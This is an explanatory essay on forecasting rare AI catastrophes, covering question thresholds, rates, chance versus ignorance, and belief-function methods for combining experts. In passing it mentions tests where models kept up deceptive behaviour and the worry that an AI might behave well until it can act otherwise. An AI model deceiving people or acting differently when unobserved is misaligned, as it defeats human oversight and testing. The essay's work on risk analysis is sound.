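# Forecasting rare AI catastrophes: separating chance from ignorance and testing the forecasts

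## What is being forecast, and the two kinds of uncertainty

A forecast of AI catastrophe is the probability someone assigns to an event in which AI does harm on a very large scale, such as a cyberattack that brings down power grids, the use of a weapon that an AI system helped design, or the loss of human control over systems more capable than their makers. Most methods for making and checking these forecasts come from older fields, including nuclear engineering, earthquake science and the study of forecasting tournaments. Those fields usually have some record of failures to work from, but no such record exists for AI catastrophe, and the published forecasts differ very widely.

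In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official dismissed such talk as a "doom loop". Public statements like these are hard to compare because the speakers may have different events in mind. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In the spring of 2023 they asked 22 people how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were experts in the subject who were worried about AI. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, people picked for their record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, usually on short-range questions. After eight weeks of reading and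 argument, the median answer was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics, about 170 times lower. The medians had started at 25% and 0.10%.

No outcome exists yet to settle the disagreement, and even waiting until 2100 may not settle it. If the century ends without a catastrophe, the evidence would favour the sceptics by about five to four, because they gave that result a probability of 0.9988 and the worried group gave it 0.80.

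### What a question has to contain

Many serious warnings are too vague to check as forecasts. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This warning may be reasonable, but a reader cannot tell from it whether Christiano agrees with Hubinger, since a "meaningful" risk could be 1% or 30%, and the "very near term" could end in 2027 or 2035.

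*Testing earthquake predictions* (2008) gives the example of a forecast that there is a 90% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within 100 km of San Francisco in the next 30 days. After 30 days, anyone with an earthquake catalogue can check whether it happened. A forecasting question about AI also needs a harm threshold and a deadline, but unlike an earthquake forecast, it needs a rule for deciding whether AI caused the harm.

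The threshold for a catastrophe can affect a forecast more than any other part of the question. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with its standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, the median by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Both events could accurately be called an "AI catastrophe", yet the same panel's figures for them, with the same deadline, differ by a factor of somewhere between 12 and 62.

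When a threshold joins several conditions with "or", an event only has to meet the easiest one. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, in which panelists answered in rounds and saw one another's answers in between. Its threshold was more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts put the chance of meeting this threshold within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. The financial threshold is practically the same as in the survey that used 50 deaths, so a ruinously expensive software failure that killed nobody could qualify in either survey.

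How much forecasters disagree depends on both the severity of the outcome and the deadline. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked their 22 participants about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, a halving of the world's population, or average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10. For at least one of these before 2100, the worried group's median was 35% and the sceptics' was 7.6%, a factor of less than five. Over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. No thousand-year forecast deserves much weight, and many participants said so about their own. Still, the two groups are not far apart on whether AI will eventually do something terrible, and a good part of the original 170-fold gap comes from disagreement about how bad things will get and how soon.

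A forecast of AI catastrophe also depends on what counts as caused by AI. In the 2023 study, AI counted as the cause if more than 80% of a panel chosen in advance believed that the catastrophe would not have occurred without AI developments after 2022. This test is broad. It would include a pandemic whose makers got crucial help from a chatbot, and it might include a war over chip factories that the AI boom had made valuable enough to fight over. Some experts in the 2026 survey argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. If they are right, a forecast that uses a broad attribution rule will gradually become a forecast of catastrophe in general.

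A low threshold creates the opposite problem, because ordinary economic change can meet it before anyone makes a forecast. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a Delphi panelist who called one such question "severely flawed". The panelist pointed out that if generative AI puts 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 a year out of work for a year, the damage already exceeds a million dollars, whatever everyone else has gained. The lost wages in this example come to ten million dollars. To exclude such cases, the question's writer has to say whether the harm must come from a single event and whether benefits elsewhere count against it.

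Even a well-written question can exclude events its author cared about. The 2026 panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released.

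### Rates and exposure

A forecast with a threshold and a deadline gives a probability for one stretch of time. To compare forecasts over different stretches, analysts use a rate, which is how often an event happens per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for the event to happen, and it can be measured in years, flights, or millions of uses of an AI system. The rate multiplied by the exposure gives the expected number of events. Seismologists often state their forecasts this way. For example, the five Italian models in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) produce an expected number of earthquakes for each small bin of space, time and magnitude.

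An expected number is not yet a probability. To get from one to the other, cut a period of T years into n very short slices. Each slice has a chance of rate × T / n of containing an event, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − rate × T / n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter, that product approaches exp(−rate × T), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one event is whatever is left over:

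P(at least one event in T years) = 1 − exp(−rate × T)

At a rate of 0.04 a year, or one event every 25 years on average, the expected number of events over the 24.5 years from the middle of 2026 to the end of 2050 is 0.98. The probability of at least one event is 1 − exp(−0.98), or 62%, which is also the expert panel's figure for the smaller kind of disaster. The expected number is higher than the probability because it counts a future with three disasters three times, so it would be a mistake to read 0.98 as a 98% chance. For very rare events the difference is negligible. At a rate of one in ten thousand a year, both calculations give about 0.245% over the same period.

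The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that what happens in one period doesn't affect the next. If the rate changes from year to year, the forecaster replaces rate × T with the sum of the yearly rates. The 2026 panel's answers are close to what a constant rate would give. The experts gave even odds that a disaster, if it happens by 2050, would come by 2035, which puts the overall probability of a disaster by 2035 at roughly 31%. A constant rate of 0.04 a year gives 32% by the end of 2035.

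Years may be the wrong unit for measuring AI accident rates. If companies run twice as many AI agents next year and the rate of serious accidents per million tasks stays the same, the yearly rate doubles even though no single system has become more dangerous.

### The draw, the contents and the urn

Everything so far has taken the rate as given. Suppose an urn holds a hundred balls, one of them red. Once a year someone draws a ball and puts it back, and a red ball means catastrophe. A forecaster who has counted the balls will give the next draw a 1% chance of red, and studying the contents further will not improve that forecast. The remaining uncertainty is called *aleatory uncertainty*, from the Latin for a dice player. It is the uncertainty that counts as chance in a given model, and even someone who knew the model's rates exactly would still have it.

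Now suppose that the lid is shut and the forecaster has never seen inside. There may be no red balls at all, or there may be ten. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, uncertainty from lack of knowledge, and it covers both ignorance of the true rate and ignorance of which model of the world is right. Unlike chance, it can shrink. A look under the lid would remove it, and a long run of draws would wear it down. The forecaster with the closed urn might still say 1% for the next draw, the same number as the one who had counted. The two would then react quite differently to fifty white balls in a row: the first would learn a good deal about the urn, and the second nothing. (The mathematics of this comes in the next section.)

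There may also be no urn. A person behind the curtain could be picking each ball by hand, or adding a red one after every draw. A forecaster who had allowed for every possible mixture, from no red balls to a hundred, would still be wrong, because the truth was not on the list. This is *ontological error*, a mismatch between reality and the whole forecasting model, including the uncertainty represented in the model. It is hard to allow for, because as soon as the forecaster thinks of the person behind the curtain and gives that idea some probability, it becomes ordinary epistemic uncertainty. The remaining error comes from whatever the forecaster failed to think of, and only a comparison with what actually happens can reveal it.

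Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on the model. Drawing a ball from an urn is usually treated as chance, but a camera fast enough to follow the hand would make the result partly predictable. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* says that earthquake forecasts have to be probabilistic because earthquakes are physically complex and we lack knowledge about them. With better physics, some of the uncertainty we attribute to complexity can be reclassified as lack of knowledge. Similarly, most models of a cyberattack treat whether a particular employee clicks on a malicious link as chance, although the employee may have had reasons that a more detailed model could include.

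Uncertainty about AI catastrophe seems to come much more from ignorance than from chance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, starts from this premise in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* and argues that probability is therefore not always the best tool ("p(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also calls the uncertainty largely epistemic.

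The 2023 study fits that view. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains (the sceptics' median was 90% and the worried group's was 88%). They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing every living person would stay difficult even for a very advanced system, and how well society would respond. Chance may play some part in each of these, but the two groups mostly held different beliefs about the underlying odds.

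### Why AI catastrophe is a hard case

In most fields, this kind of ignorance shrinks as records accumulate. There is no past AI catastrophe to record, and Touzet and colleagues explain why forecasters also lack the usual substitute, an engineer's knowledge of the parts. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers in an AI model to fit data, so its developers have no blueprint for predicting its behavior. Researchers outside the companies often cannot examine those numbers at all. Observing a model in the laboratory helps, but cannot show for certain how it will behave elsewhere or when it interacts with users and other models.

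The technology also changes while people are studying it. A geological fault will be much the same next year as it is this year, so past earthquakes are informative about future ones. Three years without a catastrophe from one generation of AI models are weaker evidence about the next generation, because the underlying risk can change with the models.

Some of the danger comes from people who mean harm and who, unlike earthquakes, adapt to precautions. A criminal who finds one system well defended will try another, so a model of such a risk has to include an adversary's choices as well as the failure rates of equipment. Defenders adapt too. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey doubted that any AI disaster would reach a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. A forecast could also prompt a government to act and prevent the disaster, which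 would make the forecast look like a false alarm.

Finally, *Improving judgments of existential risk* warns that the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve rigorously, and by then it may be too late to act on the answers. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The other kind of existential catastrophe in the 2023 study would take a million years to confirm, because it was defined as a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least that long.

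## How a forecast separates chance from ignorance

As bare numbers, the 1% from the counted urn and the 1% from the closed one look the same. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, risk consultants who did much of their work in nuclear power, worked out a way of writing forecasts that keeps the difference visible. They wrote that whenever an analyst presented a curve of probabilities, somebody would ask how confident the analyst was in the curve. Taken literally, this asks for confidence in a state of confidence, but Kaplan and Garrick thought the people asking had a sensible question in mind.

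### Probability of frequency

They began by giving separate names to two ideas that are both usually called "probability". A *frequency* is the result of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. It is a fact about the world, even if the trials are only a thought experiment. A *probability* is a degree of belief. To set its scale, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. They defined "probability 0.632" as the confidence a person has in drawing number 632 or lower. A person can have the same confidence about a horse race, or about something that will happen once or never.

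A forecaster can give the chance of heads on a coin's next toss as a single number. For the share of heads in the next 10,000 tosses, the forecaster needs a curve that shows how strongly they believe in each possible share. Kaplan and Garrick called this curve a "probability of frequency". The forecaster can calculate the single number from the curve, but not the curve from the number.

For an event that either happens or doesn't, let θ (theta) be the chance of the event in one period. A two-level forecast consists of θ, which represents chance, and a distribution over the possible values of θ, which represents ignorance. To get the predictive probability, the one figure left after averaging over everything the forecaster is unsure of, multiply each possible value of θ by the forecaster's belief in it and add up the results:

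P(event in the next period) = E[θ]

E[ ] stands for an average weighted by the forecaster's beliefs. Averaging discards information about how sure the forecaster is of the probability. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin known to be fair with a coin about which nothing is known, so that every bias is equally likely. The predictive probability of heads is 1/2 for both. They also ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may also give each answer a probability of 1/2, but could find the right one in a dictionary.

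Averaging over the possible values of θ is still safer than picking one. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026), which models what software downtime and delay cost companies, describes a "plug-in" method as conventional. This method sets each uncertain quantity to a central value, such as its median. If a forecaster thinks a danger is probably nil but possibly large, the median is zero, so the method will give a risk of zero.

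Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to build the distribution over θ from all the available evidence using Bayes' theorem, and they held that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same result. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, whose two groups still disagreed widely after weeks of shared reading. A defender could reply that the participants shared the reading but not everything else they had learned in their lives. This is true, but it makes the claim that rational people must agree nearly impossible to check.

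### Two forecasters who both say 2%

Suppose an AI system runs month after month, and in any month it may cause a serious accident that leaves the system running and the forecasters alive. Let θ be the probability of such an accident in a given month. Forecaster A is sure that θ is 2%. Forecaster B thinks there is a 90% chance that the system cannot cause such an accident and a 10% chance that it has a flaw that makes θ 20%. B's predictive probability for next month is also 2% (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2).

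If an accident counts as 1 and a clean month as 0, the variance of next month's outcome (its average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p), where p is the predictive probability. For both forecasters that comes to 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. A standard result, the law of total variance, divides it in two:

p(1 − p) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The first term measures chance. It is the average variance that would remain if the forecaster knew the true θ. The second term measures ignorance and is the variance of θ itself. A is certain of θ, so A's second term is zero. B's first term is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016, and B's second is 0.1 × 0.2² − 0.02² = 0.0036. The total depends only on p, because E[θ²] is subtracted in the first term and added in the second, so it cancels.

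B doesn't know whether the system has a flaw, but by this measure more than four fifths of B's uncertainty is still chance. Even if B learned that the system had a flaw, B couldn't predict which months would have accidents.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Accident next month | 2% | 2% |
| Variance from chance | 0.0196 | 0.0160 |
| Variance from ignorance | 0 | 0.0036 |
| At least one accident in ten months | 18.3% | 8.9% |
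| Three or more accidents in ten months | 0.09% | 3.2% |
| Accident next month, after five clean months | 2% | 0.7% |
| Accident next month, after one accident | 2% | 20% |

The forecasters' predictions differ over any period longer than one month. A gives ten months without an accident a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, which leaves 18.3% for at least one accident. B expects accidents only if the system has the flaw, so B's probability of at least one accident is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 8.9%. Both expect 0.2 accidents on average over the ten months. B's all fall in the 10% of cases where the system has the flaw, so B gives three or more accidents a probability 37 times as high as A does.

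A and B also learn differently. A flawed system would get through five months without an accident with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, while a safe system would be certain to. Bayes' theorem multiplies B's starting belief in each possibility by the probability of the record under that possibility, which gives 0.1 × 0.33 for the flaw against 0.9 for safety. B's belief in the flaw therefore drops from 10% to 3.5%, and B's forecast for the sixth month drops to 0.7%. A single accident would rule out the safe system and raise B's forecast to 20%. A's forecast stays at 2% whatever happens. That would be unreasonable after four accidents in a row, but A's model gives no probability to any other rate.

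One month's outcome cannot distinguish the two kinds of forecaster. Both gave a 2% chance of an accident in the first month, so any fair way of grading that one forecast must give them the same grade, whether or not an accident happens. The difference appears only over repetitions, in how the forecasts change as results come in and in how the losses cluster.

The variance from ignorance measures this clustering exactly. A's probability of an accident in both of the first two months is 0.02², or 0.0004. B's is 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.004. The difference, 0.0036, is B's variance from ignorance. As long as θ stays fixed and the months are independent once θ is known, Var(θ) always equals the covariance between any two months, which measures how far their outcomes tend to go together. Shared ignorance therefore makes random events dependent, and an analyst who treats it as chance may miss the dependence.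 Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, regard this as the more important reason for engineers to keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

How much this matters depends on the size of the rates. Engineers who estimate how often earthquakes will bring down a building are unsure of some of its properties, and those properties stay the same from one earthquake to the next. A calculation that redraws them for each earthquake therefore wrongly treats the outcomes as independent. According to Beck et al. (2022), in *On the ergodicity assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*, earlier work found the resulting errors negligible when the annual collapse rate is small, but they could be significant for milder damage and for failure probabilities over a building's lifetime. The same is true of the accident example. If B's flaw caused accidents in 0.1% of months instead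 of 20%, and A lowered θ to match B's new average, both would put the ten-month probability at about 0.10%. The split makes a large difference when the forecaster thinks the rate might be so high that the event would probably happen within the forecast period.

Some forecasts of AI catastrophe do include such rates. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying*, corrects its author's earlier argument about an imaginary AI called SketchyBot. The argument was that if running SketchyBot for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This calculation assumes that the 5% is a new, independent risk each month. But the 5% could instead reflect uncertainty about SketchyBot itself, with a 5% chance that it destroys everything on the first day and a 95% chance that it is completely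 safe. In that case the risk is 5% however long it runs, and surviving the first day removes it.

Commenters on the post pointed out that what matters is whether the months are independent, which doesn't correspond perfectly to the split between chance and ignorance. Suppose an AI's values come out wrong in 5% of cases when it is first switched on, purely by luck. This risk is due to chance, but it doesn't compound over time for one system. Now suppose an AI gives a disastrous answer to 1% of possible questions, and nobody knows which ones. Although the uncertainty comes from ignorance, the risk grows with every new question, because finding one bad answer does little to help predict the next. In the two-level model, this case has a known θ of 1% per question. Whether the month-by-month arithmetic applies therefore depends on what stays fixed from one repetition to the next.

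### Whether the split is real

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. They argue that the terms have a clear meaning only "within the confines of a model of analysis" (quoted in Hüllermeier and Waegeman). Textbook definitions instead make the division sound like a fact of nature. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, sum up the usual account in a table that describes aleatory uncertainty as objective and epistemic uncertainty as subjective.

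*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) objects that some uncertainty in fundamental physics is irreducible because of the theory itself, not because of the analyst's choice of model. The objection seems right, but it helps little with AI catastrophe, where the events analysts treat as chance are mostly things like a person's decision to attempt an attack.

Machine-learning researchers have made a more damaging criticism. They use the two words (usually "aleatoric" for the first) to describe the predictions of trained models, and Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that each word has come to cover several different quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, the noise in the process that produced the training data, the noise in the test data, or the average uncertainty of the predictions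 once the model's parameters are fixed. "Epistemic" can refer to how much unlimited data would reduce a prediction's uncertainty, or to uncertainty about the parameters, which may have little effect on the prediction. These quantities generally differ, though they coincide in special cases. This matters for Forecaster A because all of A's uncertainty is chance according to A's model, but that is no evidence that the real θ is 2%.

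*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025), a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives a simple case in which two definitions of epistemic uncertainty lead to opposite answers. A learner has narrowed θ down to two possibilities, 0 and 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if it means the number of possibilities still open. Variance fits the first definition, since Var(θ) is 0.25 when the learner is split evenly between 0 and 1 but only 0.083 when every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count this against variance, because a learner who finds every value equally likely seems to know less. They trace the difficulty to using a single distribution to represent a lack of knowledge. Some analysts prefer intervals or belief functions,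 which the next section describes.

Even with a definition, the two quantities can be hard to tell apart in practice. The ICLR post reports an experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues, who compared standard estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty across twelve methods. The two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they carried almost the same information. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure a neural network's epistemic uncertainty, but less of one for a forecaster like B, who writes down the distribution over θ explicitly rather than extracting it from a network.

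The common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove also fails in some cases. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with an example. A fair coin has been flipped and hidden. All the data come from one place, where the results are random and unrelated to the coin, but the forecaster has to predict the result in a second place, where it always matches the coin. No amount of data from the first place helps, while a single observation from the second would remove the uncertainty. Young concludes that nobody can call an uncertainty reducible without saying what kind of new data is available.

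### Stating the repetitions

These criticisms show that the two words need precise definitions, but not that the distinction is useless, and most of the critics don't claim that it is. The ICLR post recommends keeping both words and saying each time exactly what they refer to. Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace them with "reducible" and "irreducible", which they say require a measure of loss, a rule for learning from data, and a source of new data. In the accident example, the loss is squared error, which makes variance the measure of uncertainty. The rule is Bayes' theorem, and the new data are further months of the same system. B's 0.0036 is then the average reduction in variance that an endless run of months would bring. Five months would bring about 0.0023, nearly two thirds of it.

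A different source of data gives a different split. Suppose B's 10% comes from the training process, which by luck produces the flaw in one system out of ten. For one system watched over ten months, whether it has the flaw is a fixed unknown, and the probability of at least one accident is 8.9%. For ten separately trained systems, each running for a single month, the luck is drawn afresh every time and the probability is 18.3%, the same as A's. B's 10% counts as ignorance in the first case and as chance in the second, and neither label is a mistake. But if the 10% is B's doubt about the training method itself, so that either every system has the flaw or none does, the ten separate systems are back at 8.9%. Anyone who wants to know how the risk grows with the number of AI systems has to decide which of these B meant. (Seismologists settle such matters by declaring beforehand which observations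 count as repetitions, as the section on testing explains.)

A forecaster can use the two-level model without believing that θ exists anywhere in the world. *It's all in your head* (2026) points to a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that all probability is degree of belief. Suppose a forecaster regards a series of months as *exchangeable*, meaning that the order of the results carries no information, so that an accident in March followed by a clean April is exactly as likely as the reverse. If this is true of a series that could go on forever, then the forecaster's probability for any particular sequence with k accidents in n months must have the form

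E[θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

for some distribution over θ. In other words, anyone who treats the months as exchangeable is already reasoning as if there were an unknown chance with a spread of belief over it. What the forecaster has to defend is the judgment that order doesn't matter. For an AI system whose developer replaces it every few months, that is a good deal to defend.

### Chance and ignorance in AI risk

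AI risk most resembles chance where there are many similar trials. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies the constant-rate model to the components of a self-driving car. In one example, it uses 2,000 hours of driving without a failure to estimate how often a car loses track of its lane. In this model, the time of the next failure is a matter of chance, but the rate is still partly unknown. As *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* says of engineers who estimate wind loads from past weather, "we are looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". Forecasters could plausibly treat other things the same way, such as how many people try to misuse a chatbot in a given month, or whether one of millions of routine tasks happens to hit a weak spot in the software.

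Other parts are the same in every trial, and the urn with the closed lid is a better picture of these. A model either has enough knowledge to help an amateur build a biological weapon or it doesn't, and every copy has the same knowledge. Similarly, if a training method tends to produce systems that work against their makers, that tendency applies to every system trained with it. Running a million copies for a day is therefore far from a million independent tests of either question. Designers of self-driving cars can reduce this kind of dependence by using different types of sensor and training each on separate data, although according to the driving framework, the remaining dependence is hard to estimate from rare failures. AI companies that run one model in millions of places have mostly given up this protection.

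Most routes to catastrophe combine chance and ignorance. In the case of cyberattacks on a power grid, the number of attempts in a year may be roughly random around some rate, but whether current AI systems can carry out such an attack has one answer that applies to every attempt. A forecaster who multiplied a small chance of success by the number of attempts would be wrongly treating the attempts as independent. This would overstate the chance of at least one successful attack and understate the chance of several.

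The disagreements that Rosenberg and colleagues recorded, such as the one over dangerous goals, are nearly all of this shared kind. A few quiet years may not settle them. B learned quickly because a flawed system would have shown itself in one month out of five. The SketchyBot post questions whether absence of danger is strong evidence of safety in advanced AI, because a system might behave well until it is in a position to do otherwise. In that case, the quiet years resemble the data from the first place in Young's example. Safe and dangerous systems would produce the same record, and researchers could tell them apart only with a different kind of observation, such as examining a system's internal workings or testing it when it believes it is in that position.

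## Stating ignorance without a single probability

Forecaster B in the last section didn't know whether the AI system had a flaw, but still gave it a 10% chance of having one and assumed a 20% monthly accident rate if it did. Perhaps nobody has good grounds for such exact figures about an AI catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) therefore proposes that experts state how much evidence they have for a catastrophe and how much against it, and leave the remainder unassigned.

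Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET, mentions tests in which AI models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. That figure describes chance within the tests. A probability of catastrophe also has to account for when a model would start to deceive people and how society would respond, which experts still don't know.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn explains the method with a six-sided die. An observer has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. At least one face has a star, so the *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. As many as four faces could have one, so the *plausibility* is 4/6. If pressed for a single probability, the observer can say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

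Belief measures the evidence for a proposition, and plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance, which for the die is 3/6. If the observer turned over the last three faces, belief, plausibility and probability would all be equal.

Belief in a proposition and belief in its opposite don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Lohn puts belief in Mustard's guilt at 80% but belief in his innocence at zero, because an unreliable witness can still name the right person. Assigning an ordinary probability would require an extra assumption about how often that happens.

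Dempster–Shafer theory, developed by the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, lets an analyst give weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe a system failure that any of three components, A, B or C, could have caused. An expert on component A puts the probability that A was the cause at 0.3 and knows nothing about B or C. A conventional analysis might give B and C 0.35 each, which Sentz and Ferson consider far too precise for someone completely ignorant about both. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the analyst can assign the remaining 0.7 to "B or C" as a group.

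Lohn writes an expert's view of AI risk as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. In this notation the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

### What a forecast of 25% could mean

An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which claims complete knowledge of the relevant evidence and makes catastrophe fairly implausible, with a plausibility of 0.25. The expert might also mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which claims that there is almost no evidence either way and that the little there is favors no catastrophe by three to one. The plausibility of catastrophe is then 0.997. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell which the expert means.

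Lohn gets 25% from both triplets with a formula that leaves ignorance out. If C is the certainty of catastrophe and N the certainty of none, then

p = C / (C + N)

For the die this gives 1/3, so using the formula means assuming that the hidden faces have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones. An analyst could equally well split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which would give the die a 5/12 chance of a star, or about 42%. The expert with no ignorance would stay at 25%, but [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would become 49.9%. The conversion is therefore a matter of convention, and the convention chosen determines most of the answer when ignorance is large.

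The formula also gives odd results at the extremes. Lohn suggests that some experts who say 25% may mean a belief of 0.25 with no evidence against catastrophe, or [0.25, 0, 0.75]. The formula turns that into a probability of 1. It gives a probability of 0 for an expert who has a little evidence against catastrophe and none for it, such as [0, 0.01, 0.99].

This affects one of Lohn's more hopeful suggestions. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the worried experts began at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Lohn points out that both groups could have had exactly the same belief in catastrophe, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much remains unknown. With an even split, however, these triplets give about 50% and 25%, and a sceptic who said 0.1% would be unlikely to accept 25% as a fair translation.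 Lohn offers the triplets only as a mathematical possibility, and says analysts would have to ask the experts more questions to find out what they meant.

### Combining two experts

Lohn next considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. Before combining their estimates, an analyst has to decide what the other 85% and 80% represent.

If they stand for ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so their evidence doesn't conflict. The combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.32, and the plausibility is 1.

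If 0.85 and 0.8 stand for evidence against catastrophe, the two experts' triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each of one expert's numbers by each of the other's. Agreement on catastrophe gets a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and agreement on no catastrophe gets 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining weight, 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29, goes to combinations in which the experts contradict each other.

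*Dempster's rule* discards the conflicting 0.29 and scales up the rest until it adds to 1. The belief in catastrophe is then 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042, and the plausibility is the same because no ignorance is left. *Yager's rule* moves the 0.29 to ignorance instead, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. With the same two experts, the plausibility of catastrophe is therefore 4% under Dempster's rule and 32% under Yager's. (The brief's appendix misprints 0.03 as 0.003 in two of its sums, but the totals are right.)

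In Lohn's third case, an analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies the evidence on both sides by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, which leaves so little conflict that the two rules give nearly the same result. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which resembles an average. The last column of the table shows each result as a probability, with the ignorance split evenly.

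| What the experts' figures mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility | Even-split probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Remainder is evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Remainder is evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.175 |
| Experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
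| Experts are 30% reliable and share evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Dempster's rule can give 4.2%, a lower figure than either expert's, because both experts are below 50% and each therefore counts as evidence against catastrophe. Someone who starts at 50:50 and treats the two forecasts as independent evidence would get the same answer from Bayes' theorem. With the 25% and 0.1% from the 2023 study, and no ignorance on either side, the rule gives 0.03%. That is a third of the sceptics' figure, even though half the evidence came from people who were worried. The independence assumption is poor here because forecasters of AI catastrophe have mostly read the same arguments.

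The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh. In *Zadeh Example*, a guide to software for these calculations, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another doctor says 99% concussion and 1% brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so the conflict is 0.9999. Dempster's rule discards all of it and scales the remaining 0.0001 up to 1. The result is certainty that the patient has a brain tumour, although both doctors thought this very unlikely.

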